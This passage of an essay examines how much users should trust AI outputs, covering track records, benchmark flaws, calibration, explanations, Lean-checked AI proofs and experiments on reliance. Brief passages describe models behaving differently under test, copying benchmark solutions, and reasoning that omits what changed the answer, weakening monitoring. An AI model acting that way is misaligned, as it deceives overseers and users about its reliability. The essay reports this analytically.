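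As Humphreys says, one error can therefore matter much more than its frequency suggests. It lowers her credence because of what it reveals about how the system handles masks, not because of the harm it did. She would have learnt just as much about that if the system had mislabelled a masked friend in a holiday album. Still, we often learn more from serious errors than from trivial ones, because investigators look into them and because some are mistakes that a working system would almost never make.

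The user should consider potential harm when deciding what to do, just as a physician should admit a patient whose risk of a cardiac event is only 30%. A user who is 99% confident in a match might question the suspect but refuse to arrest him on the match alone. If she lowered her credence because an arrest is serious, and also required a higher credence before making one, she would count the seriousness twice.

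High-stakes uses may still have a different error rate. People have more reason to disguise their faces at a border than when they unlock their phones, so a face recognition system's track record on phones may not apply at the border. If so, the user should change her credence because other people are trying to fool the system, and she should do this even if she has nothing to lose.

### Changes since the test

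A record can also go out of date even if nobody alters the system, because the cases may change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* gives the example of a celebrity being diagnosed with a rare condition, after which many more people ask their doctors about it.

The publicity changes the base rate, which matters here as it did on the lopsided questions. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. If 10% of those who asked used to have the condition and now only 1% do, the share of its positive results that are correct falls from half to one in 12. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would miss this drop, because that figure would still be 90%.

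Developers often respond to such changes by retraining the system on new data. The user's track record is then for an earlier version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* introduces the term "update opacity" for cases in which even experts who inspect a system can't explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. For example, a doctor enters a patient's details and receives one diagnosis, then enters the same details for a similar patient after an update and receives a different one. The same can happen if she moves between two hospitals that have each retrained the system on their own patients.

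Even if a developer's tests show that a new version is more accurate overall, it may be worse for some users. Suppose an update raises the number of right answers on 1,000 test photographs from 900 to 920. It may have kept all 900 right answers and added 20, or it may have corrected all 100 old mistakes and made 80 new ones. If the new mistakes are all on passport photographs, accuracy on those could fall from 98% to 60% while the published average rises from 90% to 92%. A user who works only with passport photographs would then be better off with the old version.

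Researchers can measure this with a compatibility score, which is the proportion of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In this example, the score is 100% if the update only adds right answers and 91% if it introduces 80 new mistakes. A user who learns only that average accuracy rose by two points can't tell which happened.

The score also affects what she should believe when the two versions disagree. With 80 new mistakes and 100 corrections, they disagree on 180 photographs, and the new version is right on 100 of them, or 56%. With no new mistakes, it is right every time they disagree. Her reason to prefer the new version's answer can therefore be anywhere from very weak to excellent, depending on how many new mistakes came with the corrections.

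People who use a system repeatedly learn when to rely on it, but an update can make those lessons wrong. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* cites evidence that the joint performance of people and systems drops sharply after an update and recovers as users adjust. The paper considers several remedies, but most explanations of outputs cover only the current version, and developers often fail to revise the documents that describe a system. Even a revised document may be too general to help with a particular case. Human experts change their minds too, but a doctor can ask a colleague why his advice has changed since last year.

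A user who has noticed an update can treat the old record with caution. But someone who uses a system over the internet may not know that its developers have changed it. She could then keep relying on a figure that was accurate when she read it but no longer applies to the system.

### Flaws in the test itself

So far the user has known how the system scored on each kind of question. In practice she usually gets a single figure from the developer or a testing organisation. She has not seen the questions, written the answer key or marked the answers, so the track record is often as hard for her to check as the output.

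Testers often compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro measure how well systems can change real software projects, using an automatic test to check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the older benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew this recommendation later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

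An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Separately, five software engineers looked at each suspicious task, and by their reviews 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the set. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. Since the engineers examined only the tasks the filter had picked out, there may be more broken tasks among the rest.

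According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed and 144 failed. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, 482 sound ones remain. A model with this score could have passed all 482, or it could have passed every broken task and only 338 of the sound ones, so its pass rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

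By the same figures, the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken tasks, because it failed only 144 tasks altogether. For about 69 of the broken tasks, the fault engineers cited most often was that the tests checked too little. At least 36 of the passes therefore came on tasks with some other main fault, such as requiring unspecified details. The model may have guessed those details or seen the original solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Copying would not help a user whose problem nobody has solved yet.

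Marking errors can considerably change the results in the running example. Suppose the system scored 90% on a test that accepted every right answer but also 30% of the wrong ones. The system was then right only 86% of the time, and its likelihood ratio is 6 instead of 9. If the test instead rejected 5% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, the system was right 95% of the time and the ratio is 18. When the system contradicts the user, who is right 80% of the time, her credence in its answer should be 60% in the first case and 82% in the second, compared with 69% if the published figure is accurate.

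Even a test with sound questions and perfect marking can mislead if the system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only then. The laboratory measurements were accurate but did not describe the cars on the road. An AI system may do something similar without anyone programming it to. Test questions often look different from what users type, with tidier wording or an obvious marking scheme, and a model could learn in training to respond to these cues.

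If the user thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the system is right only 70% of the time outside tests, she should expect it to be right 85% of the time when she uses it. Another thousand test questions of the same kind would not change that estimate, because the system could recognise those as tests too. To learn more, testers would have to disguise their questions as ordinary requests or check answers that the system has already given to real users.

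## What stated confidence, explanations and partial checks add

So far, the system in the running example has answered only "yes" or "no". A chatbot may also give a percentage or an explanation, and the user can often check some of its other answers or ask a second system the same question. Any of these can change her credence, but only to the extent that it would probably have been different if the answer were wrong.

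### A percentage beside the answer

To measure calibration, researchers sort a system's answers into groups by stated confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. Suppose the system in the running example displays "99%" beside some answers and "80%" beside the others, and testers find this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
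|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 80% | 400 | 330 | 82.5% |

Confidence is 4 points too high in the first group and 2.5 points too low in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 3.4 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

The percentages in the table are more useful than "90%" beside every answer, even though that would give a calibration error of zero, because a user who has the table can read "99%" as 95% and "80%" as 82.5%. Suppose she has answered "no" and the system returns "yes". If her own errors are equally common in both groups of answers and independent of the system's, her credence in "yes" should be 83% when the system displays "99%" and 54% when it displays "80%". Without the percentages, it would be 69% in both cases. She can correct for predictable overconfidence, but no correction will help if the system states the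 same confidence for right and wrong answers.

Most users have no such table and go by how sure the text sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked participants how likely it was that a language model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. Participants who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's own probabilities. The gap may differ for newer models, but the experiment shows that a system can contain useful information about confidence that doesn't reach the user.

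A developer's confidence in its own system's answers is also evidence, though few developers have published enough forecasts for anyone to check their calibration. In February 2026 OpenAI released its attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge in which leading mathematicians set research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After experts had commented, OpenAI thought that at least five attempts were likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had also been confident in another attempt that turned out to be wrong. One such failure doesn't show overconfidence, because someone who is rightly 90% sure of each of six proofs still faces a 47% chance that at least one is wrong, if the errors are independent.

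### Explanations that the user can check

In the earlier contract example, the user concluded that the customer cannot cancel early, but the system said the customer can, which left her 69% confident in its answer. If the system adds that clause 14 allows cancellation within 30 days, she can check that clause. If it is there and means what the system says, she has first-order evidence that doesn't depend on the system's reliability. She can confirm this even though she misread the contract as a whole, perhaps because she skipped that page, since checking one clause is much easier than finding it.

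Often she can check only part of an explanation. Suppose that in disagreements like this one she finds a flaw in 60% of the explanations for wrong answers and mistakenly finds one in 5% of the explanations for right answers. If she finds no flaw, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, and her credence in "yes" should rise from 69% to 84%. If she finds a flaw, it should fall to 16%.

An explanation that merely sounds right is much weaker evidence, because a language model can write fluently in support of a false answer. Suppose she finds the explanations plausible for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so a plausible explanation should raise her confidence from 69% to 70%. She may feel she has learned more than that, because she now has an explanation of why the customer can cancel.

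Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that changed the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. Among cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that reading such reasoning had become a less dependable way to monitor what a model is doing.

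Whether an unfaithful explanation is a problem depends on how the user means to use it. If she can check every step from the contract to the answer, she doesn't need to know whether the system went through those steps. But she may want to find out whether the system has already counted a fact she was about to add, or whether it answered "yes" only because her question made clear that she hoped for "yes". An unfaithful explanation can mislead her about both, even if everything it says about the contract is true.

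### Whether clinicians need explanations

Doctors and ethicists disagree about when a clinician is justified in using an opaque output in a medical decision. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions. The Explanation View requires an after-the-fact explanation that lets the clinician understand why the system produced the output. According to the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. Defenders of the Validation View point out that doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing how they work, because controlled trials showed that the drugs were effective.

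They also doubt that the available explanations explain much. One common kind, the heat map, colours the parts of a lung scan that mattered most to the output. It shows which area mattered but not why, so the clinician has to infer the reason. She will probably assume that the system responded to whatever she finds suspicious there. Like Koskinen, they add that an after-the-fact explanation may not show what produced the output.

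Holm thinks the Explanation View can survive both objections, because developers can add text that names the relevant features, and because a simplified account can still explain something, as the ideal gas law does even though it misdescribes real gases. The comparison is a good one, but physicists know at what pressures and temperatures the ideal gas law breaks down because they have measured real gases. A clinician would still need similar measurements of when a heat map or a paragraph of text departs from what the system does.

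Holm's positive argument starts from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient should deliberate together on the basis of the best evidence. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation is more likely to have good results than the alternatives. Holm thinks she needs to know this to make an informed choice. Holm accepts that validation may give the doctor good reason to think the system is right, and that it may be enough for other kinds of decisions.

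So the argument concerns consent more than credence, and even as an argument about consent, it seems to require the wrong information. The patient mainly needs to know what is likely to happen to her under each treatment, and a validated system could give her those probabilities without explaining how it works. She also needs to know what counts as a good result in the system's rankings. If its developers ranked treatments by survival alone, and she would accept a slightly higher risk to keep her breasts, the top-ranked treatment may be wrong for her. Holm makes a related point with a patient called Hannah, whose values rule out statistically favoured treatments, so probabilities alone cannot settle what she should do.

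Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, defend transparency for its benefits to the doctor. They do not claim that it is necessary, or even that hospitals should prefer transparent systems all things considered. They count a system as transparent only if a practitioner can feasibly learn what mattered to the output, either from the model itself or from a second model that imitates it very closely.

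In Lim and his co-authors' main example, a doctor has settled on treatment X when a transparent system recommends Y. She finds that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. Lim and his co-authors concede that she would have reached the same decision by deferring to an opaque system. But with the transparent system, she also learns something she can use with the next patient, and in another case she might find that the link with ethnicity was a mistake and reject the recommendation.

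Transparency would also help the user who settled for a credence of 80% because she did not know whether the output already reflected a reason of her own. A faithful list of what the system considered would tell her whether to move to 69% or 90%. The benefit depends entirely on the list being faithful, and Lim and colleagues remain neutral on whether anyone can build sufficiently faithful explanations for the most capable systems. If nobody can, a hospital may have to choose between a system that teaches its doctors something and one that is right more often. (Explanations might also make doctors defer more than they should, which only experiments can settle.)

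### What a clean sample shows

A user who can't check the output in front of her may be able to check others. Suppose an office picks 100 of a system's outputs at random, has experts examine them, and finds no errors. If the system's error rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

If the error rate were 3% or more, the chance of finding no errors in 100 checks would be less than 5%. This is what it means to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. The upper limit after n checks with no errors is roughly 3/n, so the office would need about 300 such checks to lower it to 1%. One error among the first 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

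The limit is a cautious bound, not the user's credence that the next output is wrong. If she began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 100 clean checks her credence that the next output is wrong should be 1 in 102, or about 1%. If she had instead believed that the system was right 90% of the time, she should now doubt that figure, because such a system would give 100 right answers in a row only about once in 38,000 tries.

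All of this depends on random selection. Suppose 800 of the system's last 1,000 outputs were easy to check and all were right, while half of the other 200 were wrong. The system was still right 90% of the time overall. An office that checks 100 of the easy outputs will find no errors, however often it repeats the check. If it checked 100 outputs chosen at random, about 20 would be hard to check and it would find about 10 errors.

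People rarely choose easy outputs on purpose, but they check what they have time for or know how to check. The outputs left unchecked are the ones for which they most need the system. Random selection doesn't fully solve this, because a random sample may contain outputs that no expert can assess. If the office quietly drops 10 such outputs from a sample of 100 and finds the other 90 correct, it has learnt only about outputs that people can check. Experts may also miss mistakes. If they notice only half of them, finding none in a sample of 100 puts the true error rate below about 6%, rather than 3%.

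### A second system

Asking another system the same question is much quicker. If two systems are each right on 90% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 questions both will be right on 810 and both wrong on 10. When they agree, they are therefore right 810 times out of 820, or about 98.8%. If the second system copies the first, they always agree, but their shared answer is still right 90% of the time, so the agreement adds no evidence.

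Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, and the user can again estimate where by counting disagreements. If d is the proportion of questions on which the two systems disagree,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{they agree}) = \frac{0.9 - d/2}{1 - d}$$

Independent systems with these records disagree on 18 questions in 100. If she finds only 10 disagreements in 100, she should be about 94% confident in an answer they agree on.

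There is good evidence that language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random on a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure shows that a person who consults two leading chatbots from different companies should not multiply their likelihood ratios as if their errors were independent. The person would also need to know how often two models are wrong together, which this figure does not measure.

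A second opinion is worth more if it comes from something that fails in different ways. A calculator is a better check on a chatbot's arithmetic than another chatbot. For mathematical proofs, the nearest equivalent is a proof checker.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results that an unreleased model had produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

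This case includes almost every aid discussed so far. The manuscripts are explanations that a reader can in principle check line by line, but many are too hard to follow. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that one of them claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, compared the text to the writing of someone on psychedelics. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) would have put another manuscript "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

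OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A reader could easily take the consultation as a sign that the mathematicians had checked the results.

The most important aid was Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). The Unique Games Conjecture was one of these results, so Aaronson could be fairly sure it was true even though, as far as he could tell, no human had yet understood the proof.

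### What a Lean proof certifies

To formalise a result, someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean. The code compiles only if each step follows logically from the definitions and earlier steps, except where the writer has left a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or assumed something by adding an axiom. Once a reader has confirmed that the proof contains no placeholders or extra axioms, they need to trust only Lean's checking program, which is short and which many users have searched for faults. The reliability and opacity of the model that wrote the proof make no difference.

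The computer cannot check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. For example, in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 when computed with the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because they include no negatives. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore be true in Lean but false in the ordinary sense. A theorem's assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them.

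A person who knows the field has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, though not the proof. This can be far less work than refereeing a long paper, but it is not trivial. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any program could solve a certain kind of logical puzzle. The model's disproof dates from 16 October and its Lean version from the next day, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). A formal statement of the hypothesis has to define what a program is and what counts as one step. If a definition let a program multiply numbers of any length in one step, a Lean proof might refute a different hypothesis from the one researchers proposed. Three specialists, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, are to lead the review.

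A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof it was based on is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They took a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more, and wrote a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead.

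They found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI had published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can have solutions that break down after a finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean code needs five, so it establishes a weaker bound by a different argument. Elsewhere, the paper's bound and the code's depend on different quantities.

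Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution and the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. It also reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper. Once experts have confirmed the Lean code's formal statement, a reader who only wants to know whether solutions can break down can rely on it, but one who wants to use the four-derivative bound in her own work has to check that bound herself.

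The same paper argues that no general procedure could guarantee faithful translations from mathematical prose into Lean. It claims that resolving the ambiguities in such prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but mathematicians can still establish that a particular translation is faithful, just as programmers regularly establish that particular programs stop.

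### Results without a formal proof

The results that had a Lean proof give a baseline for judging how much less a reader should believe those that had none. If she gives a 3% chance that a formal statement differs from the theorem in the paper, and thinks the theorem would still be true 80% of the time in that case, her credence in the theorem should be 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.8, or 99.4%. Expert confirmation that the formal statement matches the theorem would raise it further.

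For the rest, the model's reliability matters again, and it is hard to estimate. OpenAI itself warned in its repository notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". One day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Three out of 722 can't be taken as the error rate, because nobody had carefully read most of the others. Counting three failures is also misleading, because there was one mistake, which two of the papers inherited. A reader who is 90% sure of a result, and 90% sure of a second argument that builds on it, should be only about 81% sure that both hold.

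The number of problems the model attempted is another reason for caution. If each of the 372 families counts as one solved problem, about 3,600 remain unsolved. If the model had produced a convincing but false proof for 1% of those, about 36 of the published families would be false, or roughly one in ten. Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the published results, because they could see how often the model gave up and how often it claimed a proof that later failed.

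The lack of a Lean proof is some evidence against a result, because a false theorem can't have a valid proof. Suppose 90% of the main results are true, including all of the 42% with Lean proofs. Then 48 of every 58 unformalised results are true, or 83%. If OpenAI formalised 80% of the main results, only half of the remaining 20% would be true. So each new Lean proof should make readers a little more doubtful of the results still without one, as long as OpenAI has tried to formalise them all and the missing proofs aren't just due to Lean lacking the necessary definitions in some fields.

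These percentages are invented, but expert opinion is compatible with them. Sutherland expects that most of the results will prove correct or fixable and that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. His main concern is the results without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the formalised manuscripts first. That would also have helped with the shortage of readers. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. His 30 are not a random sample of the 722, but they suggest that the Lean proofs may be spread unevenly across the results a particular specialist cares about.

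Asking another AI system is a poor substitute for either kind of check. The Information Age writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about at least one of the high-profile results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". A model might produce that verdict for almost any claim to have solved a famous problem. If it would reject 90% of the false claims and 70% of the true ones, its verdict should lower a reader's credence in an unformalised result only from 83% to about 79%. The verdict should hardly change her credence if the result has a Lean proof whose statement experts have confirmed.

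A mathematical paper usually claims that its results are new as well as true. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a smaller set of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. A proof checker can't detect missing citations, so a reader can be almost certain that a theorem is true and still have little reason to believe that it is new.

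Outsiders can't check one later result at all. In October OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics rests, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has kept it private while five physicists decide what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Until the proof is released, an outsider's credence has to depend on how often the model's other long proofs have held up and how willing she thinks OpenAI would be to announce a proof that might not hold up.

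## How people update on AI advice in experiments

A user who combines an AI output with her own verdict has to give each the right weight and allow for whatever the two have in common. Experiments can test how well people do this. If they do it badly, they might do better to adopt the output and ignore their own reasons, as preemption recommends, even though perfect weighing would be better still.

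People can give an AI output too little or too much weight, treat it as independent of their own judgement when both rest on the same evidence, or accept wrong outputs about as often as right ones. These errors need different remedies. Telling people to trust a system more would help those who give it too little weight, but it would do harm where they have counted the same evidence twice, and it would not help anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones.

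### Radiologists and a chest X-ray system

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists gave the probability that a patient had, for example, an airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can mean fluid, pus or blood. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probabilities, or both. The system, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and uses only the image, so the results are out of date as evidence about the technology.

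To find out how the AI changed a radiologist's mind about a particular patient, the experimenters had 33 radiologists assess the same 60 patients under all four experimental conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Most of the medical conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

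The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never received, did improve their accuracy slightly. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of the AI's probability and the radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists had useful evidence that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's probabilities.

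### Too little weight

To measure the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with those that Bayes' rule would have given. They used the logarithms of the odds, which turn multiplication into addition, and estimated two weights, *b* for the AI's evidence and *d* for the radiologist's own:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{odds on own evidence})$$

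Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives their own evidence and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26.

In the running example, a weight of 0.26 would reduce the system's likelihood ratio from 9 to about 1.8 (9 to the power 0.26), and a weight of 0.88 would reduce the user's own ratio from 4 to about 3.4. Her credence in the system's answer would then be 86% instead of 97% when they agree, and 34% instead of 69% when they disagree. She would therefore favour her own answer in every disagreement and get 800 of the 1,000 questions right, the same number as she would without seeing the outputs.

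Her credences would still be better than if she had ignored the system. Their average squared error, where lower is better, would be 0.116, compared with 0.160 if she gave all her own answers a credence of 80%. But giving every output a credence of 90% would reduce the error to 0.090, so a user who weighs as the radiologists did would do better to rely on the output alone. If she gave her own answer its full weight, she would have to give the output at least 56% of its proper weight for weighing both to be more accurate than relying on the output alone.

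### Ignored dependence

The radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays, so their evidence overlapped a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model in which the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own fitted their answers much better than models in which they accounted for the overlap.

This mistake can move a credence in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's X-ray and puts the probability of the condition at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, she treats the output as evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. With the weights above, she moves from 60% to 67%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow. If the AI usually gives about 70% when a shadow like this turns out to be the condition, its 30% is evidence against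 the condition, and she should have gone below 60%.

A person who only underweights an output still gains from it, because she moves in the right direction, though not far enough. If she ignores the dependence between the output and her own information, she can end up worse off than if she had never seen it, as happened to the radiologists. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own estimates when Bayes' rule would have lowered them, and their accuracy fell. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

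Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's probability. In their calculation for airspace opacity, radiologists would handle about half the cases if a missed diagnosis were harmful enough, mostly without the AI. This supports letting the AI replace the radiologist when it is confident, and withholding its probability from the radiologist when it is uncertain.

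### Combinations compared with the better of the two

Experiments on tasks other than radiology have had better results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

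The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. The AI is better in the running example, and in more and more real tasks as AI systems improve. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from a single study, in which the AI was equally accurate on both:

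| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. The figures fit this explanation. On the hotel reviews, people could have scored 69% by following the AI in a random 78% of their disagreements with it. On the birds, choosing at random would have given them between 73% and 81%, so to score 90% they must have had some ability to tell which of the AI's answers were wrong. If the explanation holds generally, the track-record argument for never overruling a better source is strongest for people who are worse at the task, who most need the source.

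These experiments are also history, since they all predate the language models that people use now. Later studies have looked at those models directly.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance on language models

Researchers call accepting a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that under-reliance has been studied less, although it can do as much harm. In the running example, a user who always follows the system accepts 100 wrong answers, and a user who never follows it rejects 180 right ones. A study that counted only accepted errors would make the second user look wiser, although she gets 100 fewer questions right.

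Older research found tendencies both to avoid algorithms and to favour them. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what happens when people consult the same language model repeatedly. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The experimenters told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students and for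 the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it argued against every student's own answer.

In the first experiment, the students learnt the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose AI adviser had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. In the second experiment, the students never learnt the correct answers, and 90% and 89% switched, respectively. The students' trust started high and fell only when they found out that the adviser had been wrong.

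A third experiment, with 420 students, was designed to make persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students switched if the model had been right before, and 21% switched if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

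If someone starts out treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, and the AI then gets its first four answers wrong, she should think the fifth has a 1 in 6 chance of being right and not switch to it. A student with long and good experience of chatbots could reasonably want more than four failures before giving up on one. But people can't count failures without feedback, and many users get none because they ask about things they can't check.

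The students could sometimes tell good advice from bad without a track record to go on. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, which covered questions they felt sure about, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the fifth conversations, which covered questions they felt unsure about and so most needed advice on, it persuaded them no more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

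The model's arguments also mattered. In the third experiment, some students saw only a message stating "the correct answer". Across all conditions, 17% switched after such a message and 42% after a conversation. Users may therefore give too little weight to a bare "yes" and too much to one that comes with five minutes of fluent argument. However, Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible, even with false claims. Their figures show how people respond to a system set up to mislead them, and people may be less misled by ordinary mistakes.

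### Whether visible reasoning increases deference

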